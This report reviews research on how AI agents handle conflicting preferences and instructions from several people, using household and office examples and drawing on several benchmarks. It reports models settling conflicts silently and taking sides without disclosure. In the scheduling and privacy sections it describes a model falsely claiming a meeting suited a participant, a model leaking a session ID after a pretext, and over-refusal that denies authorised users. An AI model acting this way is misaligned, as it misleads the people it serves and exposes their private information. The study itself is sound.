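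A condition can also fit most of the evidence and still be wrong. In another of Yang, Xu and colleagues' cases, a firefighter usually drinks on Fridays and Saturdays but not from Sunday to Thursday. But he drank on a Wednesday before a day off and refused on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he works the next day, so an agent that learned the weekday rule would give bad advice before a Saturday shift.

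### The office report

In the office example, the manager wants a short weekly report, and the two engineers want a detailed one. All three answered from their own accounts, so the agent can attribute each answer to a different person.

If the agent could send each team member a different version of the report, length would be a personal preference. But suppose the team is sending a single report to a client. The agent checks the contract for a page limit, which would override everyone's preferences, and finds none.

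The agent then asks what each person needs the report for. The manager reads it just before a Monday meeting and wants the conclusions on one page. The engineers want three pages of test results so that they can repeat the tests. A one-page summary with a three-page appendix satisfies all of them, so their answers don't conflict. A two-page compromise would be too long for the manager and too short for the engineers.

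The agent should still show them the plan before adopting it, because it may have misunderstood their reasons. For example, if the manager has to check and sign every page, an appendix defeats the purpose of a short report, and the conflict is real.

### How well models handle an unresolved conflict

Yang, Xu and colleagues' cases come from TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 conflicts in the memories of 40 fictional people. In each case, a model receives 8 to 11 memories about one aspect of a user's life, mixed with six less relevant ones, and a request that omits the information needed to interpret them. The user's preference depends on an unstated circumstance in 193 cases, the user's behaviour keeps reversing in 121, and sources disagree about a fact in 227. Each case has only one principal. Other people and organisations, such as a sister, a former husband or a clinic, appear as sources of information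 about the user.

Since these cases have no single right answer, two language models graded the responses from 0 to 4 on each of five skills. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even the best averaged less than 15 out of 20. The table gives the five models' average scores on a balanced subset of 60 cases for every skill except staying faithful to the stored memories.

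| Skill | GPT-5.4's grade | Claude Opus 4.7's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | 3.27 | 3.02 |
| Explaining it | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| Matching confidence to the evidence | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Asking a question that would help resolve it | 1.54 | 1.69 |

The models were much better at detecting a conflict than at acting on it, and every model was weakest at asking targeted questions. They did worst when the user's behaviour kept reversing. They described the history accurately but tended to recommend a fixed plan as if the user would stick to it.

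*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents that order deliveries and book travel for simulated users. Some tasks depended on a conditional preference, and the agent had to ask the user or check its surroundings to learn which condition applied. Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks and 27.4 on the conditional ones, while DeepSeek models averaged 44.1 and 27.8.

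Models also seem better at working out when each of two memories applies than at recognising that the two truly conflict. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, gave GPT-5.4 the relevant past conversations directly. It answered correctly in 94.6% of cases when time or context showed which memory applied, but in only 68.7% when the memories truly contradicted each other. When memory software had to find the evidence, the best result on contradictions was 50.4%.

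TANGLE's main scores also come from tests in which the model sees all the relevant memories. A second test turned the memories into long series of conversations and used memory software to extract them again. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The software often kept the topic but lost the circumstance, the order of events or the source. If only one of two competing claims survived, a model could give sensible-sounding advice with no sign that the other had existed.

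Simple rules didn't solve the problem. A majority vote among the memories was tied in 28.0% of the cases with an unstated circumstance, and a program that looked for opposing words detected only 18.1% of all conflicts.

The researchers' Conflict-Aware Action Policy has the model decide how to handle a conflict before it writes a response. The model notes what is uncertain and picks one of six actions: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial. It is instructed to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

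This made confidence match the evidence more closely in all three models tested. GPT-4o also asked better questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the relevant information, so its overall score hardly changed, and it still committed to an answer in 40% of cases where sources disagreed. GPT-5.4 was the only grader for this comparison.

### Applying these results to several people

The findings about memory probably carry over to groups. Software that doesn't retain the circumstances in which one user gave each answer will cause at least as much trouble with several users, because it must also keep track of who gave each answer. A model that rarely asks one user the right question is unlikely to do better with three users.

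However, TANGLE's conflicts are unresolved because information is missing. Once the agent knows the firefighter's roster, it knows what to advise. But Ana and Ben can tell the agent everything relevant and still disagree, and verifying their answers won't help, because neither is mistaken about their own taste.

An agent that treated two household members as sources on "what the household wants" might try to decide which was more reliable and discard the other's wish as an error. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) studies the kind of problem where that approach makes sense. For example, a user's own account may contradict a device log about the same behaviour, and the system must work out which is right or decline to answer.

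A policy for groups would therefore need further actions, such as telling people that they disagree. It would also need to identify the source of its uncertainty. Suppose the agent estimates a 50% chance that tonight's dinner should be spicy. An and colleagues point out that similar predictions can arise when one person's preference is missing, when it is unclear who will be there, or when two people are known to want incompatible things. Only the third case is a disagreement. In the first, the agent should ask the person whose preference is missing, and in the second it should find out who is coming.

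### Seeing conflict everywhere

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat every difference as a conflict. TANGLE can't measure this, because all of its cases contain an unresolved conflict. SubtleMemory is more informative, because about two-thirds of its sets of related memories are compatible or differ only by time or context. But both benchmarks have only one user per history, so neither measures how often an agent would mistake different people's tastes for a conflict within the group.

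In a household, mistaking different answers for conflicting ones would be annoying and sometimes harmful. If the agent asks everyone to agree on how to take their coffee, three people have to answer an unnecessary question. If Chloe has told it privately that she is cutting down on alcohol, and it announces a "conflict" over the wine order, it reveals her secret.

Suppose, as a rough example, that an unsuitable dinner does 1 unit of harm, that answering a question does 0.15 units of harm to each person, and that asking always prevents an unsuitable dinner. Asking all three people does 0.45 units of harm, so for a single dinner it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real conflict is above 45%. If Ana's answer alone would settle the matter, asking her is worthwhile above 15%. Both thresholds fall if the agent can reuse the answers.

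Asking more questions won't always produce a stable preference. An and colleagues suggest that when someone's choices keep varying after plenty of observation, the assistant could stop looking for a single favourite, rotate among acceptable options and ask only when the consequences are substantial. If Ben picks mild one week and hot the next, and says he doesn't mind which, Ana's "spicy" may already suit them both.

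## What do language models do when people's instructions conflict?

If the agent has learned that Ana and Ben want incompatible dinners, and nobody has told it how to choose between them, its response depends on the default behavior of the underlying language model. Researchers measured several of these defaults in 2025 and 2026, though mostly in settings that differ from a household in some important way.

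### Taking a side without saying so

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave language models two opposed roles at once. One pair was a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest price. Others set a risk-taker against a cautious person, or an analyst who insists on exact figures against someone who explains things in plain words. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model, gave both roles equal standing and included no rule for resolving conflicts. Five small to mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 20 tasks for each of eight pairs.

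When the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. While doing the tasks, they stated it in only 22% of their answers. Another 36% hinted at some tension, and 42% gave no sign of it. The term "silent arbitration" refers to settling a conflict between instructions without telling anyone about it. The models usually saw the conflict when asked, so their silence can't come mainly from failing to see it. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that models also noticed conflicts among one user's memories more reliably than they asked about them.

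The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of the answers, blended the two in 30%, and answered from each in turn in 23%. In the remaining 2%, they either refused or asked the user which role to follow.

Many of the blended answers weren't balanced either. A judging model rated each answer from −2 (entirely one role) to +2 (entirely the other), and 35% of the apparent compromises were off the midpoint. The figure was 54% with a second judging model, so the exact share is uncertain. Compromises between buyer and seller leaned the most, with 62% favouring the buyer. Similarly, an agent could offer Ana and Ben a "medium" curry that is nearly as hot as the one Ana wanted.

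An agent could look fair on average and still favour the same side whenever a particular subject comes up. Across all eight pairs, the one-sided answers split almost evenly between the first and second role, at 52% to 48%. But 48% of all buyer-and-seller answers sided with the buyer and only 14% with the seller.

The way the prompt presented the roles affected how the models handled the conflict. Lee and colleagues compared presenting them as one person with both roles, as two personas held simultaneously, and as a list of traits with no role names. On average, about 28% of the answers would have had to change category for the results of two presentations to match, compared with only about 3% for ordinary paraphrases of the same presentation. Keeping the personas distinct led to more answers that addressed each in turn, while the list of traits led to more one-sided answers. The answers'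 average lean toward one side changed much less, so a different presentation may make an answer look more balanced than it is.

The result for unnamed traits may matter for how agents store preferences in memory. A note such as "likes spicy food, likes mild food" resembles the presentation that led to more one-sided answers, whereas "Ana likes spicy food, Ben likes mild food" records who holds each preference. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test memory notes.

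The experiment also used two conflicting personas in one prompt rather than two people, and told the model to answer as a single person who combined them. That instruction discourages a model from pointing out that the personas clash. A model that gets instructions from both Ana and Ben isn't under that pressure, so it might disclose the conflict more often than 22% of the time. The experiment shows that these five models can recognise a conflict and still resolve it without mentioning it, but not how often they would do so with two people.

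### Two people and no rule

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studied a situation closer to the household's. Two users had to share one of five options, and the model saw both users' ratings of every option. Du focused on cases where two common decision rules select different options. One rule selects the option with the highest total rating. The other selects the option whose lower rating is highest, which protects whoever would be less satisfied.

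In one case, the first user rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. Option C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but the first user barely wants it. The ratings alone don't determine which option is better for the pair.

Du tested three models on 600 such cases with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. When the prompt asked for a joint recommendation but didn't specify how to combine the ratings, the models nearly always picked an option without asking.

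| Model | Picked an option without asking | Picked the highest total (invented ratings) | Picked the highest total (film ratings) | Changed its pick when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 43.9% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 59.2% | 60.9% | 10.0% |

Nearly all the other picks protected the less satisfied user. With invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to follow a rule of choosing the highest total, but with film ratings it was almost evenly split. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its pick in a fifth of cases when given exactly the same prompt again. A family that watched its agent choose a few dinners might infer a rule that the agent doesn't consistently follow.

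When Du told the models which rule to use, they selected the right option in all 1,500 trials, so they could apply both rules. The variation came from letting them choose the rule.

*Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) also compared models' group recommendations with known rules. Three of the four models' recommendations most closely matched those of the highest-total rule. Gemma 3's were closest to those of the "most pleasure" rule, which ranks each option by its single highest rating. Under that rule, one person's high rating can decide the group's choice even if everyone else dislikes it.

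A short instruction made Du's models ask the user. In another version of the prompt, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The models then almost never picked an option in the disputed cases. They explained what each approach would select and asked which to use. When both people had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 82.8% to 100% of cases, so the instruction hadn't just made them refuse to choose.

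It could still lead to questions that some households would find unnecessary. In another set of cases, the two users had different favourites but both rules selected the same option. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended an option in 1.0% of these cases, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some caution is reasonable, because a third rule might have selected something else. But a household that wants a quick answer whenever the common rules agree would have to tell its agent so.

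A model can tell users how it chose an option, so picking without asking isn't necessarily silent arbitration. In the case described above, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended option C and said that it was maximising the total preference. Du measured how often the models chose an option, but not how often they mentioned the disagreement.

The prompts called the person making the request "You" and the other person "Other". The main results classify each pick by the rule it fits rather than by who did better, so they don't show whether the models favoured the person making the request. The users also gave numerical ratings for every option, which Ana and Ben are unlikely to do. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have presented a model with separate, named people of equal standing who want incompatible things, with no rule for choosing between them.

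### Order, message role and stated speaker

When a model has no rule for choosing between conflicting instructions, how they reach it can determine which one it follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated three features that usually change together: where an instruction appears, which chat role carries it, and how a text label describes its source. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions, such as different ways to capitalise data field names, and reviewed the results. The instructions came from five sources: the operator who runs the system, a configuration file, the user, a software tool's output, and a saved memory note.

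The researchers tested 14 open-weight models from three families, with reasoning mode both on and off where possible, which gave 26 combinations. A program checked which instruction each of about 1.9 million replies followed. The table shows the range of results in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| Model family | First of two instructions wins, same message | First of two instructions wins, separate messages | Operator's instruction wins when sent first in the system message |
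|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72.4–90.3% | 25.0–48.5% | 6.1–17.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79.6–94.7% | 23.0–62.7% | 11.7–41.5% |
| gpt-oss | 75.1–76.3% | 53.2–53.4% | 62.9–75.7% |

The order of the instructions had a large effect, but which one it favored depended on whether they came in the same message. When they did, every model followed the first instruction most of the time. When the same two instructions came in separate messages, models followed the first one less often in all 26 combinations, and in 16 of them they followed the later one more often than the first.

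This could affect a household whose answers all reach the model in one user message. If the pattern carries over, the agent would cook spicy food more often after reading "Ana: spicy. Ben: mild." than after reading the same answers in reverse. A developer could check by comparing the results of running the request in both orders.

Lee and colleagues found a much weaker effect of order. Among the answers that leaned to one side, only 52.5% favoured the role that came first. The difference may come from the tasks, since their models could blend two roles in one answer, while Laddha and colleagues' models could follow only one instruction. Order still mattered for some pairs in Lee and colleagues' experiment. With the buyer at −2 and the seller at +2, answers averaged −0.99 when the prompt described the buyer first and −0.17 when it described the seller first.

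The effect of the chat role depended on the model family. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, every Qwen model followed a later, conflicting instruction more often. Only the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank these roles, usually followed the operator, although developers often assume that the system message outranks everything else.

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of the message's role by putting the operator's labelled text first, in either a system message or a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the text less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations. The role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, next to the operator's text. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which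 had no such tools, and gpt-oss followed the operator more often when the text was in the system message.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the effect of the stated speaker. Each source had only one label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment", and the researchers didn't test changing only the name. The results therefore show that order matters and that the effect of the role varies by model, but not whether a model would treat "mild" differently depending on whether Ana or Ben said it.

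*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested models on 31 cases in which medical rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disagreed. When the prompt named the two regulators, Doubao and DeepSeek models more often reported both positions without choosing one, while GPT and Llama models' answers hardly changed. None of the models clearly preferred one regulator overall, but they tended to choose the stricter rule, whichever regulator it came from. This is only indirect evidence about how models handle conflicts between members of a household, but it shows that an instruction's content can matter more than its source.

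Laddha and colleagues also used a keyword search to look for replies that mentioned the conflict. It found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.92% of the replies to pairs of instructions in any combination. Keywords can miss unusual phrasing, and many of the tasks called for short technical output with little room for comment. Still, a person whose instruction the model didn't follow would rarely have learned that from the reply.

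### When the prompt ranks people

Organisations can avoid some of this uncertainty by telling the agent whose instructions take priority. Yang and colleagues used Muses-Bench, which has three kinds of scenario, to test whether 26 models follow these priorities.

In the first, 2 to 10 users of a shared workspace send instructions at the same time. The prompt includes each person's authority level and a rule that the higher level wins in a conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to developing new models while an engineer asks to continue. In one test, the model has to sort the instructions into those it should accept and those it should refuse. In another, it has to carry out the right ones, which include requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

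In the second scenario, the agent guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Others try to get the information by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score measures how often the agent refuses unauthorised people, and the usefulness score measures how often it gives authorised people what they ask for.

In the third scenario, the agent has to find a meeting time that suits every required participant. In half the cases, people state their availability at the start, and in the rest, the agent has to ask for some of it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users in the second and third scenarios.

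The table shows seven of the 26 models. All scores are out of 100. The score for choosing instructions is an F1 score, which falls if the model accepts the wrong instructions or leaves out the right ones.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
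| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The strongest models were good at applying the ranking, but a model can fail either at choosing which instructions to follow or at carrying them out. Grok 3 Mini often chose the wrong instructions but carried them out well. Qwen3-4B had the opposite problem, scoring 83.8 for choosing instructions and 57.9 for carrying them out.

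Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 with compatible requests to 86.8 with conflicting ones, GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62. Disagreement may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting cases for four models with only the highest-ranking person's instructions in the prompt. This raised Qwen3-30B's score by 11.0 points and GPT-4o mini's by 5.8, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7.1. For those last two, the instructions in the conflicting cases may have been harder to carry out.

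The prompt supplies the ranking, so the scores measure how well a model follows a stated rule, not how well it learns preferences. Yang and colleagues describe their hierarchy as a setting in the benchmark, not a recommendation. A model that scores 97 for choosing instructions could still handle Ana and Ben badly, because nobody has ranked them.

In one variation, the researchers added job titles and usually gave the highest authority to someone with a junior title. They explained in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task, not on title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority despite this rule. The other three models' scores changed by less than one point.

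### Privacy and meetings

An agent that serves several people holds information they haven't shared with each other, and it can do harm by revealing that information while trying to settle a disagreement. In the privacy scenario, some models protected information largely by refusing everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so the trade-off is avoidable.

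The models often protected privacy less well as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku first refused an unauthorised person but later, after a pretext, gave them a confidential session ID while still insisting that they couldn't have direct access. GPT-5.2 showed no such decline.

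All four models tested served authorised people better when the person asking was the only user in the conversation. GPT-5.2's usefulness score rose by 39 points, but it also leaked information in 32% of conversations with a lone attacker, compared with none when other users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, protected information better when alone with the attacker. A test with one user therefore doesn't show how well an agent will protect information in a group.

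Scheduling meetings was the hardest task for most models. Even GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 80.1% of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when people gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for some of it. Llama 3 70B sometimes said that people had agreed when they hadn't. In one conversation, a participant said that he could manage only 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. The model told him that it had found a time that suited him too, and booked the meeting for 10:30.

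Much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people. In a control experiment, one organiser spoke for all the participants and answered the agent's questions from their calendars. The constraints were the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in each of the four models tested. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had everyone's availability at the start. This arrangement works for calendars because the organiser can look up the facts. If Ana answered for her whole household about dinner, the agent would learn only what she thinks Ben and Chloe want.

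The participants in these meetings have names and count equally, but the scenario doesn't show how a model chooses between them, because a meeting counts as a success only if every required person can attend. The success rates also depend on who plays the participants. Success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points when GPT-4o mini played them, so 80.1% isn't a prediction for a real office.

### Measured and suspected habits

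Du's experiment gives fairly firm evidence that three current models usually choose for two users of equal standing without asking how to combine their wishes. The evidence that models settle conflicts without saying so comes from studies of personas and message sources, and the strongest evidence that the order of instructions affects their choice comes from studies of message sources. Both behaviors could well appear with Ana and Ben, but how often they occur in households is unknown.

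Other habits are only suspected. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a rule for resolving conflicts may favour assertive wording or the role that appears most often, but Muses-Bench doesn't isolate either effect. If Ana writes "I can't face another bland stew" and Ben writes "mild, if that's all right", the agent might treat Ana's preference as stronger when she has only expressed it more forcefully. It might also favour whoever is typing, or choose mild food because it seems safer, as the models in *When Specifications Conflict* leaned towards the stricter medical rule. To test any of these habits, a study would have to keep the two wishes the same and change only the wording, the person making the request or the names attached to the answers.

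## How does the person who answers most often come to dominate?

An agent can end up favouring one person even if its language model treats everyone alike. Suppose it has asked Ana, Ben and Chloe "spicy or mild?" every week for 20 weeks. Ana replied 16 times, choosing spicy 14 times and mild twice. Ben replied three times and Chloe once, always with "mild". The agent has stored all 20 answers under the right names. If it just counts them, it will conclude that the household prefers spicy food by 14 to 6, even though Ben and Chloe have never chosen it.

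Ana's answers can outweigh the others in four ways. The agent may count all the answers together, let each new answer replace the last, search its memory in a way that mostly finds hers, or keep asking her because she replies. Ana doesn't have to intend any of this. A later section covers people who repeat themselves on purpose.

### Counting answers instead of people

A pooled estimate counts every answer equally, whoever gave it. Here 14 of the 20 answers are "spicy", so the pooled estimate is 70%.

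A per-person estimate starts with each person's own answers. Ana chose spicy in 14 of 16 answers, or 87.5%, and Ben and Chloe never chose it. If the agent gives the three people equal weight, the average is (87.5 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 29%.

| | Answers | "Spicy" | Personal share | Weight when pooling | Weight when averaging people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 14 | 87.5% | 80% | 33.3% |
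| Ben | 3 | 0 | 0% | 15% | 33.3% |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 33.3% |

Both figures are weighted averages of the same personal shares. Pooling gives Ana 80% of the weight because she gave 80% of the answers. This is equivalent to using weights of 16, 3 and 1 in the weighted sum from the first section, although nobody in the household chose those weights.

### Overwriting and searching

An agent that keeps only the latest answer still favours Ana, even though it doesn't count answers. If the answers arrive in random order, the stored answer comes from her 80% of the time and is "spicy" 70% of the time. This matches the pooled estimate because the stored answer is in effect a random draw from all the answers.

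Searching a full record can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent has 20 notes about dinner, all about equally relevant, and reads five of them before it plans a meal. On average, four will be Ana's. The agent has a 75% chance of missing Chloe's only note and a 28% chance of seeing nothing from either Ben or Chloe. In that case, it may plan a spicy dinner without any sign that somebody disagrees.

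Even when the search finds everyone's notes, the language model that reads them may give more weight to whatever appears more often. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this with four small open-weight models and questions on which sources disagreed. They presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

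Splitting the text still increased its influence in a control experiment that kept the number of slots, the headings and the prompt length the same. But in a further test with invented products, the effect varied between models and sometimes reversed.

If the same thing happens with preferences, 16 separate notes from Ana would carry more weight than one note reading "Ana: spicy in 14 of 16 answers". One note combining Ben's and Chloe's wishes might also carry less weight than two separate notes.

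Labelling each answer with the name of the person who gave it may not stop the most frequent answerer from dominating. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory information about fictional people, buildings and events, and labelled each version with its source. The models generally preferred governments and newspapers to individuals, but repeating an individual's claim could reverse that preference. The researchers then trained models to resist repetition, which reduced its effect by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences among sources.

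The effect of repetition may also grow with the amount of text. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), when a model saw only one or two documents, they had to contain distinct evidence to change its answer. With more documents, paraphrases of the same evidence changed answers more readily than new evidence did. A household agent that has run for a year would have many messages from Ana restating the same preferences.

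All three studies are about facts, and a model could treat people's wishes differently. No published experiment seems to have kept each person's preferences the same, varied only how often they answered, and measured what an agent chose for the group. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour frequent roles, but Muses-Bench doesn't test this.

GroupMemBench, the test of memory in workplace chats, doesn't fill this gap either. The program that built the chats excluded the last few speakers when choosing who would reply to a message, which made it harder for one person to dominate a discussion. Yang, Lai and colleagues also break down their main results by type of question, so those results don't show whether systems remember quiet members less well.

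### Asking whoever replies

An agent that asks whoever is most likely to respond tends to keep asking the same person. Suppose Ana has replied to 80% of the agent's questions, Ben to 15% and Chloe to 5%. The agent will ask Ana next week, get another answer, and have even more reason to ask her the week after.

Suppose the agent does this for 20 more weeks and Ana answers as before. She has now given 32 answers, 28 of them "spicy", while Ben has still given three and Chloe one. The pooled estimate has risen from 70% to 78%, although nobody's taste has changed. If Chloe had come to love chilli, the estimate wouldn't reflect it.

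The reply rates may also depend on when the agent asks. Chloe might ignore a question that arrives while she is at work but answer the same one at breakfast. Once the agent stops asking her, it can't find this out.

Experiments on group discussions give mixed evidence on whether an agent can draw out quieter people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model facilitator increased the number of facts shared by the member who contributed the fewest. It addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. But in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups of three decided on charity allocations, facilitation had little effect on how evenly members took turns. Participants still reported that it made the discussion more inclusive, so users' impressions aren't a reliable way for an agent's designer to tell whether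 everyone has been heard.

These were single discussions among people who had agreed to take part, but there seems to be no published data on how answers to a shared agent divide among the members of real households over several months.

### The main user at home

Studies of smart homes are more informative about who gets to shape a shared system. An early example, *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019), found that other household members had trouble controlling the system when its main user was away, according to a later paper on shared accounts, *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026).

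Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the person who sets up the devices the "pilot" and those who live with the results "passengers". They concluded from a survey and interviews that this division is common in homes with several users. The finished system reflected the pilot's values, and passengers found it harder to fit the devices into their daily lives.

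More recent interviews show how this happens. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and spoke with 23 parents and 23 children about energy use at home. Fathers more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. One mother, Heather, had to use her husband's phone to change the air-conditioning schedule, and said that "he is in control, and I just use them". In another family, the father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the voice assistant was broken.

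An agent that learned from activity in these homes would often attribute one person's preferences to another. Changes that Heather makes on her husband's phone would look like his. In a third family, the voice assistant responded best to eight-year-old Henry and worst to his mother, Megan, so she asked him to repeat her commands. The agent could store Megan's wishes as Henry's because the commands came in his voice. Henry would then seem to have far more preferences than he does, and Megan hardly any.

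The most active person doesn't always have the most control. Brandon, an engineer, limited his family's hot water to 42°C to save energy. His wife, Ashley, found this cold and raised it to 50°C in winter, and he turned it back down. She eventually got used to adjusting the temperature before each shower. Because someone who is happy with a default has no reason to change it, a count of adjustments could make Ashley look dominant when she was repeatedly working around Brandon's default.

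Hong and colleagues chose families that had a child aged 7 to 12 and already used smart devices, so their study can't show how common these arrangements are. They also studied thermostats, lights and voice assistants, which mostly carry out commands and schedules. An agent that learns from what people tell it could give family members more equal influence, or it could give the main user even more control if that person also answers most often.

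### Estimating each person's taste separately

The most direct remedy is to estimate each person's preferences separately before combining them. The simple shares above need one improvement, because they count Ben's three answers and Chloe's single answer as equally strong evidence that each of them never wants spicy food.

A Bayesian estimate takes the number of answers into account. It starts with a prior, which is what the agent believes before anyone has answered. A uniform prior, written Beta(1,1), treats every share of spicy choices from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each "spicy" answer adds 1 to the first number and each "mild" answer adds 1 to the second, so Ana's 14 spicy and 2 mild answers give Beta(15,3).

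For a distribution Beta(*a*, *b*), the average estimate is

a / (a + b)

and the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, is

√[ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))]

| | Distribution after the answers | Estimated share for spicy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beta(15,3) | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Ben | Beta(1,4) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Chloe | Beta(1,2) | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The three estimates average 0.46. This is higher than the earlier 29% because the prior pulls every estimate towards one half, most strongly for people with few answers. Chloe's single "mild" answer lowers her estimate only from 0.50 to 0.33.

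Now suppose Ana had answered ten times as often, with 140 "spicy" out of 160. The estimate for Ana would rise slightly, to 0.87, and its standard deviation would fall from 0.09 to 0.03. The household average would rise only from 0.46 to 0.47, while the pooled estimate would rise from 70% to 85%. More answers from Ana should make the agent more certain about her preference without giving her more influence.

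The standard deviations also show whose preferences the agent knows least about. If the three estimates are independent, Chloe's estimate accounts for 62% of the variance in the household average, Ben's for 30% and Ana's for 8%. The agent would therefore learn very little about the household average by asking Ana again.

This method can't make up for the missing answers. Ben and Chloe have given only four answers between them, so a reasonable change to the prior can move the household average past one half. A Beta(3,3) prior, which assumes more strongly that people like both kinds of food, would raise it from 0.46 to 0.51.

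Averaging over people keeps Ana's extra answers from giving her more weight, but the method also depends on having one profile per person. If a voice system had split Ana into three profiles, each with the same mix of answers, she would be counted three times, and a simple average over the five profiles would be 53% instead of 29%.

Doing this arithmetic in ordinary code is safer than asking the language model to be fair. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that several models covered speakers unevenly depending on when they spoke in a debate, and that adding an instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias. The study measured the effect of speaking order, not of how much each person said, but it is still a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

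### Borrowing from the group

With only one answer from Chloe, the agent might want to use what it knows about the rest of the household. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that the members' tastes vary around a group average. It estimates each person's share as

(s + k × m) / (n + k)

where *s* is the person's number of "spicy" answers, *n* is their total number of answers, *m* is the group average and *k* sets how strongly to rely on it. If *k* is 2, the group average counts as much as two answers. Chloe's own answer then supplies a third of her estimate, while Ana's 16 answers supply almost 90% of hers.

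This can use limited data well, but the agent has to calculate the group average carefully. The table shows what happens with *k* = 2.

| Source of the group average | Group average | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average of the three estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one half | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| All 20 answers | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The three personal shares | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

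The first row matches the uniform prior. In the second, the group average comes mostly from Ana's answers, so it pulls Chloe's estimate towards Ana's taste. The agent gives each person's estimate equal weight, yet the result is again above one half. With stronger borrowing, at *k* = 8, the agent would estimate that Chloe wants spicy food 62% of the time, although her only answer was "mild".

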